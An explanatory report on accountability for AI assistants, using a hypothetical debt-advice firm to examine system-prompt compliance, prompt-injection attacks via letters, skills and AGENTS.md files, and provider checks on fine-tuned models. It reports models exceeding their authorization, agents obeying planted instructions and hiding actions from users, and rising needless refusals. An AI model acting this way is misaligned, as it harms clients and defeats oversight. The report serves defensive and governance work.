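Eliav also gave the models an invented encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens and asked questions about it. Up to about 64,000 tokens, roughly the length of the firm's examples, the models found the right fact at least 98 percent of the time. They did worse when asked whether a false figure was correct. They seldom agreed with the figure, but they often declined to answer instead of correcting it. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 70 percent of such questions, Claude Sonnet 5 declined 32 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash declined less than 1 percent. A client who misremembers the size of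 her arrears might therefore get a correction from one model but not from another.

Safety training can also be less effective when a request comes with a long document. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,543 risky requests and paired each with web documents on the same subject that averaged 5,424 words. They tested 16 models with and without the documents. Adding the documents lowered the share of safe answers from 73.7 to 40.4 percent for GPT-4o, from 94.0 to 76.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 74.2 to 13.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

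Part of this gap comes from the scoring. With a document, a model had to answer safely twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, while without a document one safe answer was enough. Even if the two answers were independent, the stricter scoring would have lowered GPT-4o's score only to about 54 percent. The documents also dealt with the dangerous subject, so their content may have mattered as much as their length. These models date from 2024, and their successors may do better. But a good safety score on short requests did not reliably predict performance on long ones, so the firm's safety tests should include a typical client's letter as well as the full prompt.

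There is less evidence on long conversations. McCauley and colleagues used a single user message per scenario because longer exchanges would have made it hard to separate the effect of a conflict from the effect of accumulated text. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites some studies in which models followed instructions less reliably over several turns and others in which they kept following them.

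### Eight goals and the compliance illusion

For this review, Neumann and colleagues searched a research database for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept the 287 that made a distinct claim about what system prompts can achieve. They sorted the claims under eight goals, six about the AI system's behavior and two about the prompt itself. For each goal, they found claims both for and against system prompts' ability to achieve it.

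| Goal | Claims in favor | Claims against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with someone's values | Stating values in the prompt reduces unsafe answers | Models follow values from training more reliably than an operator's |
| Accessibility of control | Anyone can change behavior by editing plain text | People who read the text can't predict its effect |
| Adaptability to a field or role | Prompts supply roles and local policies | Models forget rules in long prompts, and roles may change little |
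| Performance on tasks | Prompts raise accuracy faster and more cheaply than fine-tuning | Fine-tuning sometimes works better, and long prompts add cost and delay |
| Stability of behavior | Ranking instructions keeps behavior consistent | Behavior shifts with the order and number of instructions |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many attacks | Attackers extract prompts or use them to cause harm |
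| Implementation: writing and maintaining prompts | Repeated testing and automatic optimization improve prompts | Automatically written prompts can drift from the intended meaning |
| Auditability | Good records let auditors trace decisions to a prompt | Frequent edits make it hard to establish which version was active |

The review maps what researchers have claimed but does not grade their evidence, so the claims on each side may not be equally well supported. It also does not track how claims changed over time, which matters because models went from including 68 percent of 500 required words to including all of them within one year.

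Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle that the system's behavior does not reliably follow. An operator may then meet a disclosure requirement with a carefully written text that proves little about what users experience. They found the same confusion of text with behavior in some government policies. They think better models will not remove the problem, because a prompt only states what its author intended.

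McCauley and colleagues found that some models followed the same kinds of rules far more reliably than others. A prompt is stronger evidence of how a better model will behave, but a reviewer still needs test results to know how strong.

Prompts clearly do change behavior. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the system prompts of three Qwen3 models, reminding them not to answer questions that violate regulations. The middle-sized model's safety score rose from 69 to 84 percent, but its rate of needless refusals also rose, from 5 to 13 percent. Guo and colleagues found a larger benefit. With a safety policy in the prompt, their retrained model behaved unsafely 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.6 percent for the original, and remained about as helpful.

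Newer models also seem better at staying within limits. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task that might lead them to go beyond what they were authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, exceeded its authorization in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

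### Who is to blame when the model ignores a sound rule

Suppose the firm's assistant tells a client to pay her card first, although the rule against it was in the prompt that day. The rule shows that the firm foresaw the danger and gave the right instruction, but not that it had good reason to expect the model to obey. If 1,000 clients asked for something the firm had forbidden, a model with GPT-5.4's score would grant the request about 17 times and one with Qwen 3's score about 396 times. An operator that chose the second model without testing it can hardly put all the blame on the provider.

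Only the provider can train a model to rank instructions, and an operator that rents access can't fix a weakness in the model's weights. To divide the blame, an investigator could send the client's messages to the same model many times, with the rent rule as the only instruction. If the model often breaks the rule, much of the fault lies in the model, though the firm should have noticed such a frequent failure. If the model follows the rule on its own but breaks it when the prompt also contains 60,000 tokens of examples and 80 other rules, the cause is the firm's design, and testing the full prompt would probably have revealed the problem.

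The hardest case is a model that obeys 99 times in 100 under both conditions. The drafting and the choice of model may then both have been reasonable, and the firm's responsibility may depend on whether it had a second safeguard for advice that could lead someone to lose her home. One option is a monitor, a second model that checks each answer before the client sees it. In Guo and colleagues' trial with paid attackers, a monitor cut the attackers' success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 percent. If a firm has no such check, its sound rule may even count against it, because the rule proves the firm knew of the risk.

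## When outsiders' text enters the prompt

The debt-advice firm's software assembles a new prompt for each request, and part of the text comes from people the firm has never dealt with. Any of them may write something, by accident or on purpose, that the model treats as an instruction. The firm can therefore read every word of its system prompt and test it at full length, and still not know what the model will receive on a given day.

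### How the software assembles one request

Suppose a client uploads a letter from her card company and asks which debt to pay first. The firm's software starts with the fixed text, the rules and the 500 sample conversations. It adds descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as a benefits calculator that another company runs. Each tool's maker writes the description, which explains what the tool does and when to call it. The software then adds notes from the client's earlier conversations, relevant pages from a web search, her question and the letter.

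The assistant may also use skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular job, such as writing to a landlord. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a skill as a package built around a text file, SKILL.md, which contains a description and instructions. Some skills also include scripts and reference documents. Public marketplaces offer tens of thousands of skills, so the firm may well download one instead of writing its own.

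The model may answer at once or call the calculator. After a call, the software runs the calculator, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model. One answer can therefore take several prompts, each longer than the last.

| Part of the prompt | Author | What the firm can review before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Text at the top | The provider | Usually nothing |
| Rules and sample conversations | The firm | Everything |
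| Tool descriptions | The tools' makers | The version current at the time |
| Skill for writing to landlords | A stranger on a marketplace | The version it downloaded |
| Notes from earlier conversations | The model | Nothing |
| Web pages | Their publishers | Nothing |
| Question | The client | Nothing |
| Uploaded letter | The card company, or someone posing as it | Nothing |
| Calculator's result | The company that runs the calculator | Sample results only |

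These authors cannot fully see each other's text, as Neumann and colleagues point out, and the hidden parts can be large. In November 2026, a hacker known as Pliny published what was supposedly the complete prompt behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its coding product. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), the text had 953,659 characters, including about 330,000 for the definitions of 128 tools. The system prompt that Anthropic published for the model had 31,881 characters. The leaked text may be incomplete or altered, but if these figures are roughly right, the published prompt was about 3 percent of the whole.

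### Why a model follows text from strangers

Prompt injection got its name in 2022. In the direct form, the person typing to the assistant tries to override the operator's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the product and plants text where the model will later read it, such as on a web page or in a letter. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and Greshake and colleagues in 2023 with formalizing the distinction, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The distinction matters for blame because a client who tricks the assistant into bad advice knows what she did, while a client who unknowingly uploads a doctored letter is the victim.

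The weakness resembles an older one in databases, called SQL injection. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against taking the comparison too far. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never runs the input.

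A language model has no such separation, because the firm's rules and the card company's letter reach it in the same sequence of tokens. Training it to rank instructions only makes it less likely to obey the letter. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He advises them to assume that outsiders can mislead the model and to limit the damage a misled model can do. He also says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

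The ranking also depends on correct labels. If the firm's software pastes the letter into the client's message, the model receives the card company's words with the client's authority. Skills are a harder case because the firm installs a skill so that the model will follow its instructions. Teaching the model to treat all outside text only as information would make the skill useless.

### How often attacks succeed

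Some of the best evidence comes from contests in which people attack models for prize money. Dziemian and colleagues describe one that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email that the model would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a specified harmful action and concealed it from the user. In one scenario, the attack succeeded only if the model marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary it gave the user.

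About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a new bounty for attacks on agents running in real products.

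Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on testing published with the model in September 2026, gives Gray Swan's results for 1,804 attacks taken from these contests. Against Fable, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1 percent of the time. The rate after 15 attempts was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. Fable failed mostly in tasks where it operated a computer screen. In tasks where it called tools, which are closest to what the debt-advice assistant does, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0 percent.

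That is reassuring, but the attacks tried to trigger harmful actions. A letter meant only to shift the assistant's advice may be harder to resist. Anthropic warns that tests with a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

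P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 17.8 percent, this passes 98 percent by the 20th attempt. The measured figure was far lower even after 200 attempts, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. An operator that reads only the average can't tell whether its own product is easy or hard to attack.

Summaries can mislead too. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. Both may be right, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic's summary placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety.

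The operator's choice of model greatly affects how often attacks succeed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports tests with instructions hidden in documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent against GPT-4o and 89.7 percent against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Operators also can't count on a refusal to alert them to an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, attackers compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average, while no model refused in more than 1 percent.

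In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents.

### Instruction files that nobody reviewed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated that a skill can change after it has passed review. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how AIR built a harmless-looking skill that had the model fetch further instructions from a web address. The skill passed every check and entered popular marketplaces. AIR then replaced the page at that address, so models received instructions that no reviewer had seen. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and Nvidia. AIR, which sells security products, says that by its own count the skill reached 26,000 agents.

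AIR openly took responsibility for the demonstration, but it is less clear who should answer for the weakness it exploited. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) distinguishes the publisher of a skill, the marketplace that lists it, the platform that runs it and the user who installs it. With AIR's skill, the marketplace could say that the file was clean when it arrived, the platform could say that the user had chosen it, and the user could say that it had passed the scanners. Hoppe's account, published three months later, is subtitled "An Attack That Is Still Live".

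Four months after AIR's demonstration, an attack turned up on a real customer's computer. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, which normally contains a project's instructions for them. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how a planted copy of this file could take control of an agent. *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026) reports that the firm Forever Security caught an agent obeying such a file in a customer's downloads folder and stopped it mid-session. Websites can put files in that folder without the user noticing, so the file may have got there without anyone's approval. The attacker is the obvious culprit, but attackers are seldom identified, which leaves the maker of an agent that trusts such files and the customer who let it run to answer for the attack.

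Responsibility is easier to assign for a flaw that AIR disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces can tie a plugin, an add-on for an agent, to the exact version someone reviewed. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the reviewed version but didn't check that the code they received matched it. Only the agents' makers could have added that check, so they can hardly blame the users.

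Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *SkillSieve* (2026) cites an audit of 2,857 skills that found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent, of which 335 came from a single campaign. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157, or 0.16 percent, as malicious by their behavior. Another study, cited in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), flagged 26.1 percent as potentially risky, though a skill that looks risky may not be an attack. Because one campaign can add hundreds of malicious skills to one registry, the firm's risk depends heavily on where it gets its skills.

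### Telling the firm's error from outside interference

Suppose the client with the letter gets the wrong advice, pays her card before her rent and loses her home. The firm has its system prompt from that day and a transcript of what she and the assistant wrote. An investigator reruns her question with that prompt, and the model always puts the rent first. The investigator would naturally conclude that the model had made a rare mistake, even if a line in the letter, in print too faint for the client to notice, had told any AI system to recommend paying this account first. Nobody can check for such a line unless the firm kept the letter as the model received it.

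With a log of the full assembled prompt, the investigator can look for the cause by removing one part at a time and rerunning the prompt. In an invented example, the assistant recommends the card in 60 of 100 runs with the complete prompt, in 58 without the skill and in 1 without the letter. The letter is then the likely cause. If the number stays near 60 without the letter, the investigator should look at the other parts, including the firm's own examples. Two parts can also cause the bad advice together. If removing either the letter or the 60,000 tokens of examples stops it, the firm's own design had left the model more vulnerable to the letter, and the firm shares the blame.

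The transcript is a poor substitute for the log because a successful attack may leave no trace in the answer. Dziemian and colleagues add that full records of an agent's actions are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so a log is more useful for investigating a known harm than for noticing one. Software can still check the log for warning signs. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input, output and tool use, and looking for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

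Even a careful firm's log lacks the provider's text, which belongs at the top. Only the provider can supply that text, and its staff may have changed it since. The log also contains clients' letters and details of their debts, so the firm has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. If the firm deletes the log after a month, it also deletes the evidence for any client who complains later.

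### Defenses that also settle who was responsible

David C puts most weight on limits that ordinary software enforces, because no wording in a letter can override them. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads the card company's letter, the software should therefore block any tool that the card company couldn't use itself, such as one that changes the client's payment plan. This also makes responsibility clearer, because the firm sets the permissions that determine whether a letter can trigger a payment.

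However, an assistant can give bad advice without any permissions. For the rent rule, the firm needs a separate check on the answer, perhaps by an employee whenever the assistant ranks debts after reading an outside document. Anthropic describes a similar combination in its coding product, where one safeguard looks for injected instructions in tool results before the model acts on them and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. A firm that rents the model should find out whether these safeguards also cover its own product.

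Source labels offer limited protection. The software can mark outside text as data and name its author, which David C says can make attacks harder. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports a test of such marking against attacks that tamper with the model's task. The attacks' success rate fell from 11.1 to 8.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2 to 22.1 percent for DeepSeek V3.1, but was nearly unchanged for Kimi K2.5 (17.4 to 17.5 percent). Labels are still worth keeping in the log so that an investigator can see who wrote each passage. Filters that look for known attack phrases are weaker, since an attacker can reword the instruction.

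The firm needs to review more than the main page of a third-party instruction file, because hostile text can sit in a skill's description, instructions or scripts, as *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) warns that some of this text is invisible to reviewers. The firm should therefore examine the exact text that the model will receive. It should also keep its own copy, remove any links to instructions elsewhere, have its software verify before each use that the copy matches the approved one, and review every update.

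These steps would have stopped AIR's substitution, but they also move responsibility to the firm. Once the firm has approved and stored a stranger's skill, that text is effectively part of its own prompt. If the skill recommends paying cards before rent, the firm had the same chance to catch that mistake as it had to catch mistakes in its own 500 conversations.

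## How providers check fine-tuned models before release

When a customer sends examples to OpenAI or Microsoft for fine-tuning, the company screens the file, tests the finished model and may refuse to release it. Google and Amazon publish much less about what they check. A pass at any of these companies is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and it would be almost no evidence of whether the debt-advice firm's assistant gives good advice.

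### Why the checks exist

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that customers could easily undo a model's safety training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI cost less than $0.20. The models also answered kinds of requests that the examples didn't cover, so fine-tuning had weakened their refusals in general.

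Popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened the refusals, though less. This should worry the debt-advice firm, which means no harm and may have no harmful examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the cause is the content or the training itself. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in two ordinary datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It remained much safer than the same model trained on human-written answers. Material that is new to the model, in content or form, therefore seems to cause most of the damage. They also cite earlier work in which examples containing lists or mathematics did the most harm, and a debt adviser's answers are full of budgets and lists of creditors.

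When Microsoft introduced its checks, it said that customers feared removing a model's safeguards by mistake, and that the company also wanted to stop people who would do it on purpose (AliciaFrame, 2024, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, a post on Microsoft's blog).

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

Some OpenAI customers can train models until January 2027, and OpenAI still runs its checks for them. The customer uploads a file with one example per line, and OpenAI validates it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file must follow a set format and contain at least ten examples. Validation catches broken files, but it doesn't catch a correctly formatted example in which a client gets bad advice.

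OpenAI then screens the content. The guide doesn't describe this step, but customers have posted the message OpenAI sends when a file fails. The one in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives two possible reasons. Either the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it is an attempt to produce a model whose answers would violate them. The words "too many" suggest OpenAI tolerates a few.

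The provider then trains the model and tests the result. Fraser and colleagues reproduce the log of one job, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on more than 14,000 examples. Training took 42 minutes, and OpenAI then spent 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies before enabling it. An evaluation that fast is almost certainly automatic.

The guide lists 13 safety categories for this test, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, help with illicit acts, propaganda and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The customer can read the results in the job's record as events of the type "moderation_checks", and OpenAI suggests using them to choose additional training data. The guide does not include the thresholds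 or the test questions.

One category, "advice", covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies, so a debt-advice firm's model might pass all 13 categories even if it tells clients to pay the credit card before the rent. The guide tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure that a model suits its purpose.

### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google publish

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and checks the results itself. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one check before training and another before release. Both checks cover violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness.

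Microsoft first examines the training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories of harmful content. Microsoft then simulates a conversation with the finished model and measures how often it produces harmful content. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has allowed them to adjust the filters on their finished products.

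The page covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft's broader page on data privacy, last revised in October 2025, confirms that the company tests fine-tuned models and keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". A later auditor can therefore learn that a model passed, but not by how much.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published evidence that it checks fine-tuning data. Its *Troubleshooting model customization issues* explains an error that customers see when automated tests flag a fine-tuning job as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's terms, but lists no equivalent error for a finished model that fails a safety test. Anthropic wrote in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its fine-tuning technique preserves the model family's "low risk of harmful outputs", but did not describe a test that would show this for a particular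 customer's model.

AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic monitoring of customized versions of Amazon's Nova models once they are in use. AWS may ask a customer about suspected violations and suspend access if the answer is unsatisfactory. The page doesn't mention a check before release.

Google offers an evaluation that the customer controls. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes evaluation as an optional setting, and its sample code measures the fluency of the model's answers. Google Cloud's overview of the service lists ways to measure a tuned model's quality, but it lists no safety check by Google of the data or the tuned model.

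Google and Amazon may well run checks that they don't describe. But a customer can't show that its model passed an unpublished check, and an auditor can't judge how strict the check was.

### The same model can pass or fail

A pass threshold is only useful if the score is stable. Fraser and colleagues tested whether it is on 150 saved versions of two small open-weight models, fine-tuned on ordinary question-and-answer data. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled, using another AI model as the judge.

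In the most extreme case, researchers trained a model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that affects things like the order of the examples. One version fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests and another 82 percent, a difference of about 40 requests. Even a single version could refuse a request for racist abuse once and fulfill it the next time.

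Some of this instability would affect any test with a limited number of questions. Suppose a provider asks n questions in a category and allows up to m bad answers. If the model answers badly with probability p each time, independently, it passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to m

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. With 100 questions and up to five bad answers allowed (invented figures), a model that answers badly 4 percent of the time passes 79 percent of the time. One that answers badly 6 percent of the time should fail, but it passes 44 percent of the time. A customer that trained it three times would have a better than 80 percent chance of at least one pass without having improved anything. An auditor should therefore ask for the records of failed jobs as well as the successful one.

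Fine-tuning makes these small open-weight models unsafe more easily than the models a provider would sell. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than before. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had added some protection, though they couldn't tell what it was. The scores still varied widely between training runs. When the fine-tuned models complied with a request for hateful text, the result could be worse than anything from the original model. One produced a threat to kill someone for voting. OpenAI had released that fine-tuned model, so either its pre-release test didn't provoke such an answer or too few answers failed to block the release.

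### Detecting deliberate misuse

Some harmful fine-tuning passes the checks, and researchers have looked for better checks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to inspect fine-tuning jobs. Claude could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run its own tests. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits with different sets of tools on eight models fine-tuned for harmful purposes and five harmless ones.

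The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the provider accepts. A provider that flags models at a lower score catches more harmful models but also falsely accuses more customers.

| What the inspector could use | Harmful models detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful questions | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
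| The training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, with ten audits and a supervising inspector | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best result, 56.2 percent, is well above what the inspector achieved from the data alone or from standard questions alone, so a provider that has both the file and the finished model should use them together. But the figure depends on allowing a single false alarm. Each set of tools was tried 20 times on each of the five harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means one false alarm in 100 audits. Avoiding it would have cut detection to 6.2 percent. The supervised version was much less sensitive to such a change.

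When harmful jobs are rare, even an inspector with a low false-alarm rate can stop more honest customers than harmful jobs. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, an inspector with these rates would catch 56 of them and stop 99 honest customers. If only ten were harmful, it would catch five or six and still stop about 100 honest customers. Some of the false alarms in the study were partly justified, because harmless training had weakened a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues concluded that the inspector needed more work before a provider could deploy it. A current model would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which is more than a year old. Because Egler and colleagues chose attacks that OpenAI's existing measures missed, their results don't show what share of all harmful fine-tuning OpenAI catches.

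### Rejections that customers can't explain

Honest customers complain about having their training files rejected. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none, and had already trained GPT-3.5 on the same file. Another customer describes the same discrepancy in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. OpenAI evidently applies a different standard to training files. It may be judging what the whole file would teach a model, which checking each example separately can't reveal.

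Customers whose training files are rejected often can't tell what to change. One wrote in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* that OpenAI had not said which line was at fault. To find it, the customer was making a separate file for each example, repeated ten times, and uploading them to see which ones OpenAI refused. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI admits that its moderation sometimes blocks images by mistake, and says the company kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse". A precise explanation would help customers fix their files, but it would also help someone trying to get harmful data through.

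The test of the finished model has caused disputes too. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer wanted a refund after OpenAI flagged a model for harassment, and said the training data dealt with a specialized programming language. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained on an old dataset with the same settings and seed, and the new model failed the test, though the earlier one had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this, so the cause was probably a fault in the test. A pass or a failure therefore depends on which version of the test OpenAI was using that day, and the guide doesn't give a version number.

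These forum threads show that a firm can receive a refusal it has no practical way to understand or contest. Readers can't tell from them how common mistaken rejections are, because people rarely post when a check goes smoothly and some of the customers may be wrong about their own data.

The screening can also hinder legitimate work on unpleasant subjects. An academic who studied political discourse reported in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* that OpenAI had rejected a file containing crude language. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for an exception after the data check flagged 70 items as violent. Ayala's organization needed the items to train a classifier and already had Microsoft's permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models.

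The debt-advice firm could run into the same problem. Some of its clients mention suicide, and others describe threats from a lender. A model needs good examples of how to answer them. If the firm deletes such conversations to get its file accepted, the model may pass the safety checks but be less prepared for the clients most at risk.

### What the checks leave for an investigator

Despite their faults, the checks give an investigator useful evidence. A fine-tuned model is fixed and has its own identifier. The provider's record links the model to a customer's account, a training file and a date, and includes the result of the safety test. If the model later harms someone, the investigator can test the same weights again, as long as the provider still runs the base model. The investigator can also ask the provider why it decided to release the model when it could have refused.

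The record has gaps, especially at Microsoft, which doesn't store the training data with its evaluations, so the firm needs to keep its own copy of the file and of any messages about failed jobs. Neither company's test checks whether the assistant gives accurate advice about rent arrears, so a pass is no defense if a client loses her home because of a wrong answer.

The largest omission is the system prompt. Operators usually give a fine-tuned model a system prompt too, and Fraser and colleagues point out that it can change the model's safety score. The examples in a training file may include a system prompt, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its test uses that prompt. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft describes retesting a model when the operator changes the prompt after release, although Microsoft does filter and monitor requests to fine-tuned models in use.

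Suppose a firm's fine-tuned model passes the provider's pre-release check in March. In April, a manager adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend a loan from a company that pays the firm commission. Clients now get different advice, but the model's identifier and March result are unchanged.

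## What checks a prompt-configured product receives

The debt-advice firm can finish its 60,000-token prompt in the morning and open the assistant to clients in the afternoon. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft requires it to submit the prompt for approval or pass a pre-release check. When OpenAI first offered access to its models, it approved products before they went live, but it stopped in 2022 and now monitors what customers send. This monitoring can stop some serious misuse, but it isn't meant to catch wrong advice about rent.

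### When OpenAI approved products in advance

In June 2020, OpenAI gave a first group of developers access to its API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model. Their products had to pass what OpenAI called a production review. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the intended use, how risky and open-ended the product was, who would use it and what the developer would do about misuse. OpenAI was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. It considered products safer if they kept to certain topics, filtered their output or involved a person in the process.

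The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows how the company's pre-launch review of applications grew and ended. In March 2021, OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements. It was still reviewing applications before they went live when it abolished its waiting list that November (OpenAI, 2021). In March 2022, it reorganized the rules under the name "App Review". From October 25, 2022, developers could launch a product as soon as they submitted it. On November 9, OpenAI stopped asking them to register products.

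Even the strictest version of this review didn't require OpenAI to read the whole prompt. On an early form, OpenAI asked for a video of the product handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate, and said it would typically reply within two business days. Applicants could send a few illustrative prompts instead of all of them. They also had to state how long a user's input could be, not counting any text their software added behind the scenes, which would include a system prompt. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appears to work for the company confirmed that a high-level summary of the system was enough.

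OpenAI was approving a product idea, with a short demonstration of how the product behaved. A reviewer might have refused a debt-advice assistant as too risky, but probably would not have found one bad conversation among 500.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI argued that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the end of pre-launch review among its changes in response to developers' feedback, and credited better automated monitoring.

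A spokesperson gave another reason in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", so the queue was delaying many developers to stop a few. The approval rate may understate the effect of review, because developers who expected one may have dropped or redesigned risky products before applying. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for developers, advised reading the guidelines carefully before spending much time on an app. TechCrunch also pointed to a commercial motive, since automation reduced the work of OpenAI's reviewers and let the company take on more customers while it was under pressure to make a profit.

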